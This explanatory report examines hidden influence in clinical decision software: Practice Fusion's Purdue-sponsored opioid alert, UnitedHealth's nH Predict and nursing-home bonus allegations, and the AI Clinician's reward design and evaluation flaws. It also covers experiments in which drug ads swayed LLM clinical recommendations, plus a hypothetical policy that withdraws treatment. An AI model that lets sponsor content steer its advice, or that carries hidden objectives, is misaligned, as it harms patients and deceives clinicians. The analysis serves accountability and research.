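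Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change, despite having no experience of treating pain or prescribing these drugs. In April 2016, a Purdue physician listed concerns, including that the questionnaire could increase use of extended-release opioids and that the programme "can't look as if we are directing information or therapy". Prosecutors say this physician also signed off. A hospital that asked only whether a doctor had reviewed the alert could therefore have been told truthfully that one had.

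### What appeared on the doctor's screen

The alert went live on July 6, 2016, and had three stages. The first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. If a patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, the second suggested a longer questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life. The third displayed an instruction to make a treatment plan, with a menu of options in alphabetical order. The options included physical therapy, antidepressants, surgery, referral to a specialist, and opioid therapy, with the extended-release kind mentioned in brackets.

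Nothing on that menu was false, since opioids do suit some patients, but it left out the recommendations in a guideline on opioids for chronic pain from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public-health agency. The CDC published the guideline two weeks after the contract took effect, and staff at both companies read it while they were designing the alert.

| CDC guideline, March 2016 | Practice Fusion's alert, July 2016 |
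|---|---|
| Prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain | Opioids listed on equal terms with everything else |
| Start with immediate-release opioids | Extended-release opioids offered even to patients who had never taken an opioid |
| Keep extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain | Extended-release opioids offered for milder pain and for separate bouts of short-term pain |

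The companies took much of the menu from a medical journal article about opioid abuse, then added opioids to the menu. They left out the article's advice on preventing misuse, such as screening patients for addiction and checking the state database of earlier prescriptions.

Doctors had little reason to notice the scheme. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) quoted Jamie Weisman, a dermatologist who had used the software for five years and could not remember seeing one of the pain alerts. She called the scheme both evil and "almost inevitable" when doctors must use records systems run by private, for-profit companies.

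### How much it changed prescribing

In December 2016 Practice Fusion's staff told Purdue that the alert had already fired during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 clinicians. They reported a general shift from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. They also reported that pain scores had fallen for only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the worst result of any treatment they compared. (Those patients may have had worse pain to begin with, so this is weak evidence about the drugs.)

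A Purdue lawyer at the meeting had reservations and considered pausing the programme. Practice Fusion then sent materials for a legal review, but they did not explain the commercial purpose. The alert kept running until spring 2019, by which time it had fired about 230 million times, or roughly 230,000 times a day.

The effect on prescribing is much less certain than that total. Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The one-sentence admission includes no figures and no information on whether the two groups treated similar patients. Prosecutors also alleged that the alerts caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. Under the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the company would have to admit that claim only if it broke the agreement.

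Even if prosecutors were right, the alert rarely changed what a doctor did. If it caused 50,000 extra prescriptions, that would be one for every 4,600 alerts, and about one for every two clinicians who had seen it by the end of 2016. Hardly any of them could have noticed a change in their own prescribing. The change would have shown up only in the combined data, which Practice Fusion held.

The companies published some results on a poster at a public symposium. The poster reported that the share of treatment plans mentioning opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. But it counted what doctors wrote in plans, not what they prescribed, and it did not examine extended-release opioids. The alert also led doctors to write thousands more plans each month, so the share could fall while the number of opioid prescriptions rose. The poster did not disclose that marketers had helped design the alert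 or that their budgets had paid for it.

### The investigation and the $145 million settlement

Staff at the two companies raised doubts at least four times between 2014 and 2016, but only a criminal investigation stopped the alert. After federal prosecutors in Vermont demanded documents about Purdue, Practice Fusion assured them more than once that it had found nothing troubling. In November 2018 the prosecutors told the company in writing that it was not cooperating, and they carried out part of the investigation covertly. After they announced in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges, the company changed course and then removed every alert that a drug company had sponsored.

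Allscripts, a larger records company that bought Practice Fusion in 2018, stressed that the conduct predated the purchase. The deal with Purdue did, but the alert kept firing under Allscripts until the spring of 2019.

Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million. This included a criminal fine of about $25.4 million and forfeiture of the $959,700 that Purdue had paid. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, these covered the opioid alert, 13 other alerts that drug companies had allegedly sponsored, and claims that Practice Fusion had obtained official certification for its software by hiding its defects. The company did not admit the civil claims. The opioid alert may therefore have been one of 14 sponsored alerts, but it is the only one with an agreed set of facts.

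The criminal charges were for kickbacks. US law forbids taking money to recommend something that a federal health programme will pay for, so the crime lay in the payment. An employee who made the same change to the same menu out of malice, with no money involved, would not have broken that law. (Rules on disclosing how decision support works are a separate matter.)

Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to three felonies, including conspiring with Practice Fusion. Purdue's chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to increase opioid sales, according to the Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*. On April 28, 2026, a judge ordered Purdue to pay a fine of $3.544 billion and forfeit another $2 billion, as reported in the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. Most of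 that will go unpaid because Purdue is bankrupt. KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* (2026) puts the Justice Department's share at $225 million. The penalties cover all of Purdue's admitted crimes, of which the alert was a small part.

Other records vendors have since settled civil kickback claims. In 2022 Modernizing Medicine agreed to pay $45 million to settle allegations, including that it took money from a pathology laboratory to recommend the laboratory's services to doctors. In 2023 NextGen Healthcare agreed to pay $31 million, partly over claims that it had rewarded customers for recommending its software.

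### How far the case applies to clinical AI

Practice Fusion is the best evidence that a vendor can secretly change clinical software to serve a third party, at great scale and for almost three years. A licensed clinician made every prescribing decision, but this safeguard, often the first proposed for clinical AI, did not expose the scheme because each doctor saw one plausible suggestion about one patient.

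The alert followed written rules and learned nothing from data, so it was not clinical AI, although Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) presented it as an AI case. Anyone who compared those rules with the CDC guideline could have seen the differences. A model that has learned to favour a drug contains no such list of rules, which in principle makes tampering harder to find. Yet even the alert stayed in use for a long time, although its rules were readable.

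The case also does not show that anyone wanted patients to die. Purdue stood to gain from patients staying alive, since Practice Fusion's forecast included the value of keeping a patient on a steady dose for two years. Both companies knew that extended-release opioids could kill and promoted them anyway, which was reckless. The court documents do not attribute any particular death to the alert.

The sale also left a great deal of evidence. Purdue wanted a forecast, a contract and regular measurements of success, so dozens of emails and presentations recorded the alert's real purpose. An employee acting alone out of a grudge would need no such documents, and investigators might find only an altered setting.

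### Advertising in AI assistants

Practice Fusion's business model is common again. OpenEvidence, an AI assistant that answers doctors' clinical questions, is free to clinicians and funded by advertising and venture capital, according to Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported on December 4, 2026 that it would also connect to hospitals' records systems at no charge. There is no evidence that OpenEvidence has let an advertiser influence its answers. But with that connection it would combine free software, drug-company money and integration with patients' records, as Practice Fusion did.

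The 2014 email at Practice Fusion relied on a clear distinction between a banner and clinical advice. With a language model, that distinction can disappear, because advertising text may end up in the material the model uses to write its answer. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reported that researchers at Harvard and Mount Sinai tested this by giving 12 models 33 cases written by physicians. With a clearly labelled advertisement, the models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time, up from 35%.

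*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French account of the same experiment, explains that each model had to choose one of four drugs for a patient. The advertisement came just before the case and described the product without asking the model to recommend it. It shifted the choices of Google's three Gemini models by more than 20 percentage points and those of OpenAI's models by 3 to 18, but had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models. Only about 30% of the answers mentioned the advertisement.

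The advertisement changed which acceptable drug the models recommended but did not get them to recommend unsuitable treatments, so their answers still complied with guidelines. That limits the danger to patients, but it also means that a check against guidelines, which could have caught Practice Fusion's alert, would have missed this influence. The experiment was limited to models from February 2026 and to one advertisement and one question per conversation, and it did not measure what real doctors prescribed.

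Users may be able to counter some of this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments in which models recommended sponsored products that cost more, and found that one short instruction from the user removed the effect in all 12 models tested. The experiments involved consumer products, not drugs, and the remedy did not cover harmful sponsored products. It also requires the user to suspect a sponsor, which Practice Fusion's customers did not.

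Nina Singh, a physician, and Michelle Mello, a legal scholar, want clinical assistants to keep advertisements separate from answers, label them, and strictly limit advertisers' ability to target particular questions, according to a summary on Populer. Separation looks like the most important of these, because most of the models in the Harvard and Mount Sinai experiment shifted toward the advertised drug even though the advertisement was clearly labeled. A hospital cannot tell from the screen whether the vendor has kept advertisements from influencing the answers. If the vendor allows it, the hospital could test this by giving the assistant the same cases with and without the sponsor's material.

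## UnitedHealth: a length-of-stay algorithm and a nursing-home programme

UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, faces two sets of accusations about its treatment of frail older people. One concerns nH Predict, software that forecasts how long a patient will need in a rehabilitation facility. The other concerns a programme that places UnitedHealth's own staff in nursing homes, where they allegedly kept seriously ill residents out of hospital. Unlike Purdue, which had to pay a software vendor for influence over care, UnitedHealth needs no partner because it pays for the care, owns the forecasting tools and employs many of the people who use them. It denies wrongdoing in both cases, and nobody has proved either set of accusations in court.

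Both cases involve Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who qualify for Medicare. The government pays the insurer a monthly amount for each member, based partly on what the insurer expects care to cost. The insurer gains if care costs less than expected.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

An older patient who has had a stroke or broken a hip often goes from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy. In July 2019 UnitedHealth hired a company called naviHealth to manage this care, and it bought the company in May 2020. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed by lawyers for patients who are suing UnitedHealth, naviHealth's nH Predict software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million past patients. It then estimates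 the length of stay and a target discharge date. The complaint also alleges, citing press reports, that the software's creator built it to save insurers money.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists other estimates, including how much function the patient may regain and how much help they will need at home. These estimates are useful. A nurse who expects a patient to leave in about 20 days can arrange home care and order safety equipment in time.

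The forecast becomes a problem if someone uses it to decide how much care a patient should get. Past stays partly reflect what insurers agreed to pay for, so they may understate what patients needed. A forecast also describes a typical patient. If nH Predict's estimate is close to the median, about half of patients will need longer stays, even if the software works perfectly.

### The 1% target

In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026). The patients' lawyers allege that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the projections, regardless of what the patient needed.

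One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. Suppose a care coordinator has 50 patients with projected stays of 20 days each, or 1,000 days. The target allows 10 extra days across all of them. If one patient catches an infection and needs another three weeks, the coordinator will miss the target unless other patients leave early. The target doesn't change the software's forecast for each patient, but it gives the coordinator a reason to treat that forecast as a limit.

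UnitedHealth says its procedures rule this out. Care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, can approve coverage but cannot refuse it. They send doubtful cases to medical directors, physicians who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient. UnitedHealth Group told the court that these physicians do not rely on nH Predict when they refuse coverage, and that coordinators stopped using it for advance approvals in May 2023. In early 2026 the company had about 1,500 coordinators reviewing continuing stays and 122 medical directors.

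In the same filing, however, the company acknowledged that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay. The coordinator makes the final decision on the date, and Medicare requires regular assessments anyway. The date still matters because coordinators decide which cases to refer. A forecast that leads to a review on day 15 instead of day 25 could end coverage earlier, even if the physician never sees the forecast.

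A physician's decision is also a safeguard only if the physician has time to review the case. How carefully naviHealth's 122 physicians can do this depends largely on how many cases they receive each day. Potter describes a lawsuit alleging that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, denied claims in batches at about one a second. Cigna is fighting that case, which concerns a different system.

### The Lokken lawsuit

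Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. According to his estate's original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), his health declined in hospital, his doctor recommended hospice care, and he entered a nursing facility as a hospice resident. He then improved, and in late June a doctor cleared him to start putting weight on the leg. His physical therapists thought he was slowly getting stronger. UnitedHealth paid for his care from July 1 until about July 20, when it decided that more days there were "not medically necessary". Lokken appealed and lost. According to Potter, his family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

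The part of the refusal that Lokken's lawyers quote gives a medical reason and does not mention a forecast, so it does not show whether nH Predict influenced the decision. Lokken's estate and seven other plaintiffs have to prove that it did. They accuse UnitedHealth of using the algorithm in place of doctors, withholding its reports as proprietary, and issuing new denials after patients won appeals. UnitedHealth calls these "unfounded allegations", according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

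Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims concern the insurance contract, which stated that UnitedHealthcare's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care. He also excused the patients from completing Medicare's long appeals process, because the company's alleged conduct would have made that virtually impossible. He was ruling on the company's motion to dismiss, which requires a judge to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations, so he did not find that any of them were true.

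The surviving claims are narrow. They depend on whether software replaced doctors in making the decisions, regardless of whether the software's forecasts were accurate or the doctors' decisions were good. A win for either side would not establish whether the algorithm caused any deaths.

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to give the patients documents about nH Predict's development goals, the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and the work of its internal AI Review Board (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators, which could confirm or refute the 1% target. But it can withhold the software's data, rules and source code, so the lawsuit is unlikely to reveal exactly how nH Predict calculates the length of a stay. Elkins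 did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

A verdict is a long way off. In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, UnitedHealth Group again called the central allegation false and noted that neither side had yet questioned witnesses under oath about the facts. At a hearing on September 1, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let the company add a defence based on the government's approval of its rates, and told both sides to propose later deadlines. The previous schedule, in the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), aimed for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Three of the patients who joined the lawsuit in 2024, Carol Clemens, Frank Perry and William Hull, have since died, and their estates have replaced them.

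### The "90% error rate"

Many accounts of the lawsuit repeat the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The patients' lawyers based this figure on the share of appealed denials that they believe are overturned. They made the claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but has not yet shown. They also wrote that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, citing a study of insurance plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021. Those plans are not part of Medicare Advantage, and the study did not examine nH Predict.

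Even if both numbers were right, they would tell us almost nothing about denials in general. Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. Assume that every successful appeal means the denial was wrong and every failed one means it was right. The patients who never appealed might all have received correct denials, or all wrong ones, so the true share of wrong denials can be anywhere in this range:

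a × r ≤ share of denials that were wrong ≤ 1 − a × (1 − r)

Better numbers exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Potter reports that its insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Using 80%, the two sets of numbers give these ranges:

| Figures used | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
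|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |

Both ranges are too wide to support a claim of 90%. The second row is still worrying, because patients overturned more than 300,000 denials in one year, across all insurers and many kinds of care. The true figure within the range is hard to guess, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but the sickest people may be the least able to. Some appeals succeed because a doctor sends in missing paperwork. Others fail when perhaps they should succeed. If Lokken's lawyers are right about his condition, his denial would still appear as correct in these statistics.

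None of this shows how accurate nH Predict's forecasts were. Testing that would require independent clinicians to judge how many days of care each patient needed, including patients whose coverage continued, and to compare their answers with the forecasts.

Changes in UnitedHealth's denial rate are better evidence that something happened. According to Elkins, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But naviHealth brought new reviewers and procedures along with its software, so the algorithm may explain only part of the rise, or none of it. Humana's denial rate for this kind of care was also high in 2022, at 16 times its overall rate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana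 increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*.

The pressure to save money was probably deliberate. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare in July 2026 that documents it had obtained indicated insurers were looking for ways to deny a growing share of this expensive care.

### Hospital "budgets" and bonuses

The second set of accusations concerns nursing-home residents. UnitedHealth sells them a type of Medicare Advantage policy called an Institutional Special Needs Plan, and its health-services arm, Optum, sends nurse practitioners and other staff into the homes to help look after them. In May 2025 the Guardian reported that UnitedHealth had secretly paid nursing homes to send fewer residents to hospital. The newspaper had reviewed thousands of confidential records and interviewed more than 20 current and former employees of UnitedHealth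 and the homes. The programme operates in about 2,200 homes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's summary of the investigation.

The bonuses depended on "admits per thousand", or APK, the rate at which a home's residents went to hospital. Only homes with a low rate earned one. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren described some of the underlying documents in a letter of January 7, 2026, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). In one document, an Optum supervisor told a nursing home its "APK budget" for 2020. Two former Optum nurse practitioners also told the committee that staff earned quarterly bonuses if residents were not hospitalized for any reason.

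If the measure counts admissions "for any cause", a nurse who sends a resident to hospital with a stroke uses up as much of the budget as one who sends a resident needlessly. The senators asked UnitedHealth whether APK distinguishes emergencies from other admissions, and why the company did not judge residents' health by other signs, such as bed sores.

UnitedHealth told the committee's staff that nursing homes do not have to speak to Optum before sending a resident to hospital. This is hard to reconcile with a 2019 Optum handbook that the former employees supplied. In it, Optum told homes to avoid "bypasses", meaning transfers it did not know about, and to call it immediately even when a transfer was urgent. A home could follow that instruction and still send the resident without waiting for permission, but a nurse who calls the insurer's clinician and hears that the resident can probably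 stay may well not send them.

The Guardian later reported allegations that at least three residents died after UnitedHealth delayed or denied them care. The estate of one of them, Mary Grant, is suing the company for wrongful death. According to the senators, Grant hit her head in a fall, then vomited and had low oxygen levels. An Optum employee allegedly refused to let her go to hospital, and she died in her room, probably from the head injury and internal bleeding. Her estate's lawyers say the employee behaved like "an insurance adjuster". This is one side's version, and to win, the estate will probably have to show that the employee blocked the transfer, that this was unreasonable, and that a hospital could have saved her.

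### Resuscitation orders and the company's mortality score

According to the Guardian's investigation, UnitedHealth tracked nursing homes where few residents had do-not-resuscitate or do-not-intubate orders. It allegedly pushed nurse practitioners to persuade residents to accept such orders, because a resident without one might run up large hospital bills. Skilled Nursing News' *UnitedHealth ‘Secretly Paid’ Nursing Homes, Guardian Reports, as UHG Pushes Back* notes that the reported pressure extended to patients who had not consented. UnitedHealth denies pressing anyone.

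The company told Senate staff that Optum's clinicians discuss end-of-life wishes with every resident in the plan at least once a quarter, and more often if the resident's condition calls for it. No witness has to be present. Regular conversations are good practice in principle, since many patients have never recorded what they want. But a resident who says no and hears the same question every few months may eventually agree just to end the discussion. If nobody else was in the room, it would be very hard to tell afterwards whether the resident had meant it.

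The senators also cited a complaint by a physician's assistant who wanted to send a resident with kidney failure to hospital for intravenous fluids. An Optum employee allegedly refused and encouraged the family to switch to "comfort care", a form of end-of-life care. The resident died soon afterwards. The physician's assistant believed treatment could have reversed the condition.

UnitedHealth also told the Senate staff that it uses its own mortality risk assessment to inform the conversations. In their January letter, the senators asked for the assessment and an explanation of how the company weights its inputs. They also asked why UnitedHealth did not use an established tool, and whether it checked the prediction with the resident's own doctor before starting the conversation. They gave the company until January 28 to respond. UnitedHealth had already declined to hand over its hospitalisation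 policies or any documents about its bonuses.

Small changes to the weights can decide which residents staff approach. Suppose the assessment turned a weighted total into a probability the way Epic's End of Life Care Index does. A resident whose total is −1.4 would have a predicted risk of about 20%. If someone increased the weight on recent weight loss by 0.6, and this resident had lost weight, her total would rise to −0.8 and her predicted risk to about 31%, with no change in her health. If staff start end-of-life conversations at 30%, she would now get one. Over thousands of residents, a change like that could produce many more do-not-resuscitate orders and many fewer hospital bills.

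There is no evidence that UnitedHealth has chosen its weights for this purpose. The letter does not make clear whether the assessment learns from data, which would make it clinical AI. It does establish a serious conflict of interest, because the same company estimates who is likely to die, employs the person who discusses this with them, and pays if they go to hospital. Outsiders with the right data could check whether about 30% of the residents with a predicted risk of 30% died, although that test becomes less reliable if the prediction changes the care residents get.

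### UnitedHealth's defence and the Guardian ruling

UnitedHealth says its bonuses prevent unnecessary transfers and reward better care. The medical argument for this is sound. Nisha Hammel of the American Health Care Association, a nursing-home trade group, told Skilled Nursing News that avoidable hospital stays often harm frail older people physically and psychologically. The senators accept that insurers commonly use such plans to reduce unnecessary hospital stays. A home with a low transfer rate might have excellent nurses who catch infections early and treat them on site.

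A home where staff are afraid to call an ambulance could have the same transfer rate as that one. A fairer test would have independent doctors review what happened to residents who became suddenly ill and did not go to hospital. If UnitedHealth has good results from such a review, publishing them would help its case far more than the transfer rate does.

The company also says that the Justice Department interviewed witnesses, obtained thousands of documents and, after a multi-year investigation, declined to pursue the matter. That counts in its favour, but the account is UnitedHealth's own. Skilled Nursing News linked the account to a Medicare fraud investigation that it described as still active, so there may be two separate inquiries. Prosecutors can also drop a matter because they doubt they can prove it. And UnitedHealth was already citing the decision in May 2025, months before the Guardian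 reported on the deaths.

A judge dismissed UnitedHealth's defamation suit against the Guardian in July 2026 (Katz, 2026, *UnitedHealth Defamation Suit Against The Guardian Investigative Report Dismissed*). The newspaper called the decision a vindication of its reporting. The dismissal does not by itself prove that the reporting was accurate, because under American law a defamation suit can fail even over a false statement, for instance if a prominent company cannot show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Whether Optum's staff wrongly kept Grant out of hospital, and whether she died because of it, are questions for the wrongful-death case.

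### Changing the objective without changing the model

If naviHealth did set the 1% target, it changed its system's goal without altering the software. nH Predict would still have been estimating how long patients were likely to stay, but staff would have been working to make actual stays match the estimate. Comparing old and new versions of the model might expose a tampered risk score, but it would not reveal the target. An investigator would need the bonus schemes, performance reviews and disciplinary records. In the Lokken case, patients litigated for more than two years before they got an order for some of these.

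Secrecy makes this kind of influence harder to challenge. Nursing-home residents and their families reportedly did not know that the home could earn a bonus for keeping residents out of hospital, so they had no reason to question the advice. By contrast, Medicare's WISeR pilot rewards savings under published rules.

Nothing public shows that anyone at UnitedHealth wanted patients to die, and the company had no clear financial reason to want that. A Medicare Advantage insurer receives its monthly payment only while a member is alive, so its most profitable resident is one who lives for years and rarely needs a hospital. It could save money if a resident with very expensive needs died sooner, but UnitedHealth is accused of avoiding hospital bills and accepting the risk to patients. If the plaintiffs can prove this, its conduct would be closer to Purdue's recklessness than to Cullen's murders.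 If a resident died because an employee refused a transfer to save money, that death would still have been hastened, whatever the employee intended.

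## The AI Clinician: how a reward function decides who is treated

Reinforcement learning builds the goal into the software as a reward function, whereas naviHealth's alleged 1% target applied to its staff. The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, a 2018 research system that learned how to treat sepsis. Nobody has accused its developers of manipulating it. Because they published their methods and critics examined them closely, the system shows more clearly than most commercial products how a reward function leads to treatment decisions.

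### How the AI Clinician learned

Doctors disagree about how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give a patient with sepsis. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues looked for the answer by training an AI system on the records of intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital. They tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals.

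The team divided each patient's record into four-hour steps. At every step the patient is in a *state*, which summarises 48 measurements such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The team grouped similar patients to get 750 states. An *action* is a choice of treatment for the next four hours, combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 possible actions. The team counted what had happened to past patients to estimate how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another.

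The *reward* was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. It was given only at the end, so an improvement in blood pressure along the way earned nothing.

*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. The AI Clinician multiplied the final reward by 0.99 for every step before it arrived, so a patient who survived after 13 steps (about two days) earned 100 × 0.99¹³, or 88 points. This makes a quick recovery worth more than a slow one, and a late death less bad than an early one. The effect is mild at 0.99, but at 0.95 the same survivor would earn only 51 points, and the discount would favour short stays quite strongly even without a length-of-stay term in the reward.

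A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The computer started with a random policy and kept changing it until no further change raised the expected reward. For safety, the team let the computer choose only treatments that doctors had used fairly often.

The team also removed patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer aiming for survival. Excluding them was sensible, but it means the AI Clinician learned nothing about when stopping treatment is right. Its reward also has no term for what the patient wants.

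Using data from the test hospitals, the team estimated the policy's value at 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. Patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations had the lowest death rate. The system recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Imperial College London publicised the work in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, reporting that the system matched or beat the doctors in 98% of decisions.

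The score looks less convincing when converted back into deaths. Ignoring discounting, 84.5 points means that about 8% of patients would die, compared with the 16.4% of test patients who died in hospital. Halving deaths by adjusting two treatments would be remarkable, and no doctor had yet followed the policy.

### Why giving no treatment scored well

Old records show only what happened under the treatment that doctors chose. To estimate how a different policy would have done, researchers often use importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to agree with the new policy. Each patient's weight is a product over all the steps:

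weight = product of (chance the new policy picks the treatment given ÷ chance doctors pick it)

If the new policy always picks one action in a given state, a single disagreement with the doctor makes the patient's weight zero, and the patient drops out of the evaluation. Under a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, everyone who received either drops out, which leaves patients whose doctors saw no need for them. Most of those patients survive, so the policy looks excellent.

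Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found exactly this. They built a similar sepsis system from the Boston records, and under one common version of the method, never treating anyone seemed to beat every other policy, including the doctors' own. Their learned policy was hardly easier to judge. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 counted toward its score, and those patients had unusually short stays. (The paper came out months before the AI Clinician did, and three of the AI Clinician's makers were among its authors.)

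Some of the learned policies also recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients, even though the algorithm was rewarded for survival. Most such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die anyway, so the records associate aggressive treatment with death and include almost no patients who went without it. The algorithm therefore rated minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried, above aggressive treatment.

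The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues graphed the same comparison for their own system, for random treatment and for no treatment, and all three graphs looked much the same. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, which is enough to produce the pattern.

*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that in the AI Clinician's published results, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model the original team had built. Jeter and colleagues then tried to rebuild the system, and their version recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

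In reply, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, explained that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients. They added that the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, so it had not learned to do nothing. They also objected that their critics had used different data, a different model and a single hand-picked patient. Those objections are fair, and the rebuilt version is weak evidence about the original. But by explaining the no-drug score this way, they effectively conceded that this kind of test can give high marks to a policy that would leave people in septic shock untreated, so a hospital that relied on it alone could approve a lethal system.

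Jeter and colleagues also imagined a "policy-X" that copies doctors when patients have few other illnesses and withdraws treatment when they have many. A malicious insider might want something close to this. The AI Clinician's makers had explained their system by ranking the measurements that best predicted its decisions, and Jeter and colleagues used policy-X to argue that such a ranking does not explain why the system recommends a particular dose for a particular patient. Komorowski and colleagues answered that for policy-X the ranking would reveal which factors led to withdrawal, which was the information they wanted from it. They are probably right where an auditor is concerned, because the ranking would help the auditor decide what to investigate, though it would not show that anyone had done wrong.

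### Where the research stands in 2026

Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready for clinical use. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, they later planned a study in two NHS trusts, beginning in "shadow mode", where the system runs on live patient data but the doctors on duty don't see its advice. A second study, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), aimed to include 64 participants. Its registry entry lists the study's status as unknown, and DecenTrialz's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists the same status for the earlier study.

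The largest recent study concerns vasopressin, a second drug that doctors sometimes add when the first vasopressor is not enough. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records of 14,453 patients to learn when to start it. In the test hospitals, their system would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. Where doctors' decisions matched the system's, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower.

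Their reward was a weighted mix of death in hospital, blood pressure, lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen), an organ-failure score and the dose of the first drug. When they weighted all five equally, the link with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant, so the result depends partly on the chosen weights. *ABC’S of AI* also urges caution because the benefit is larger than randomised trials of this type of drug would suggest. A trial described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* compares earlier with later use of vasopressin, but does not test the software.

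*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviewed work on treatment, hospital operations and health apps, and found many learned policies but little evidence from trying them in practice. Randomised tests are more common for apps that send people health prompts, but these often measure whether people responded rather than whether they got healthier.

A bad policy does harm only if doctors follow it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians written cases that were hard to treat. The AI ranked treatments by predicted risk of death, a simpler method than full reinforcement learning. It had done better than doctors overall on past records but was often wrong on these cases. Physicians who saw its single recommendation chose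 the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following it would have given them the best treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians without any advice chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time, and the difference between this and 56.3% could be due to chance.

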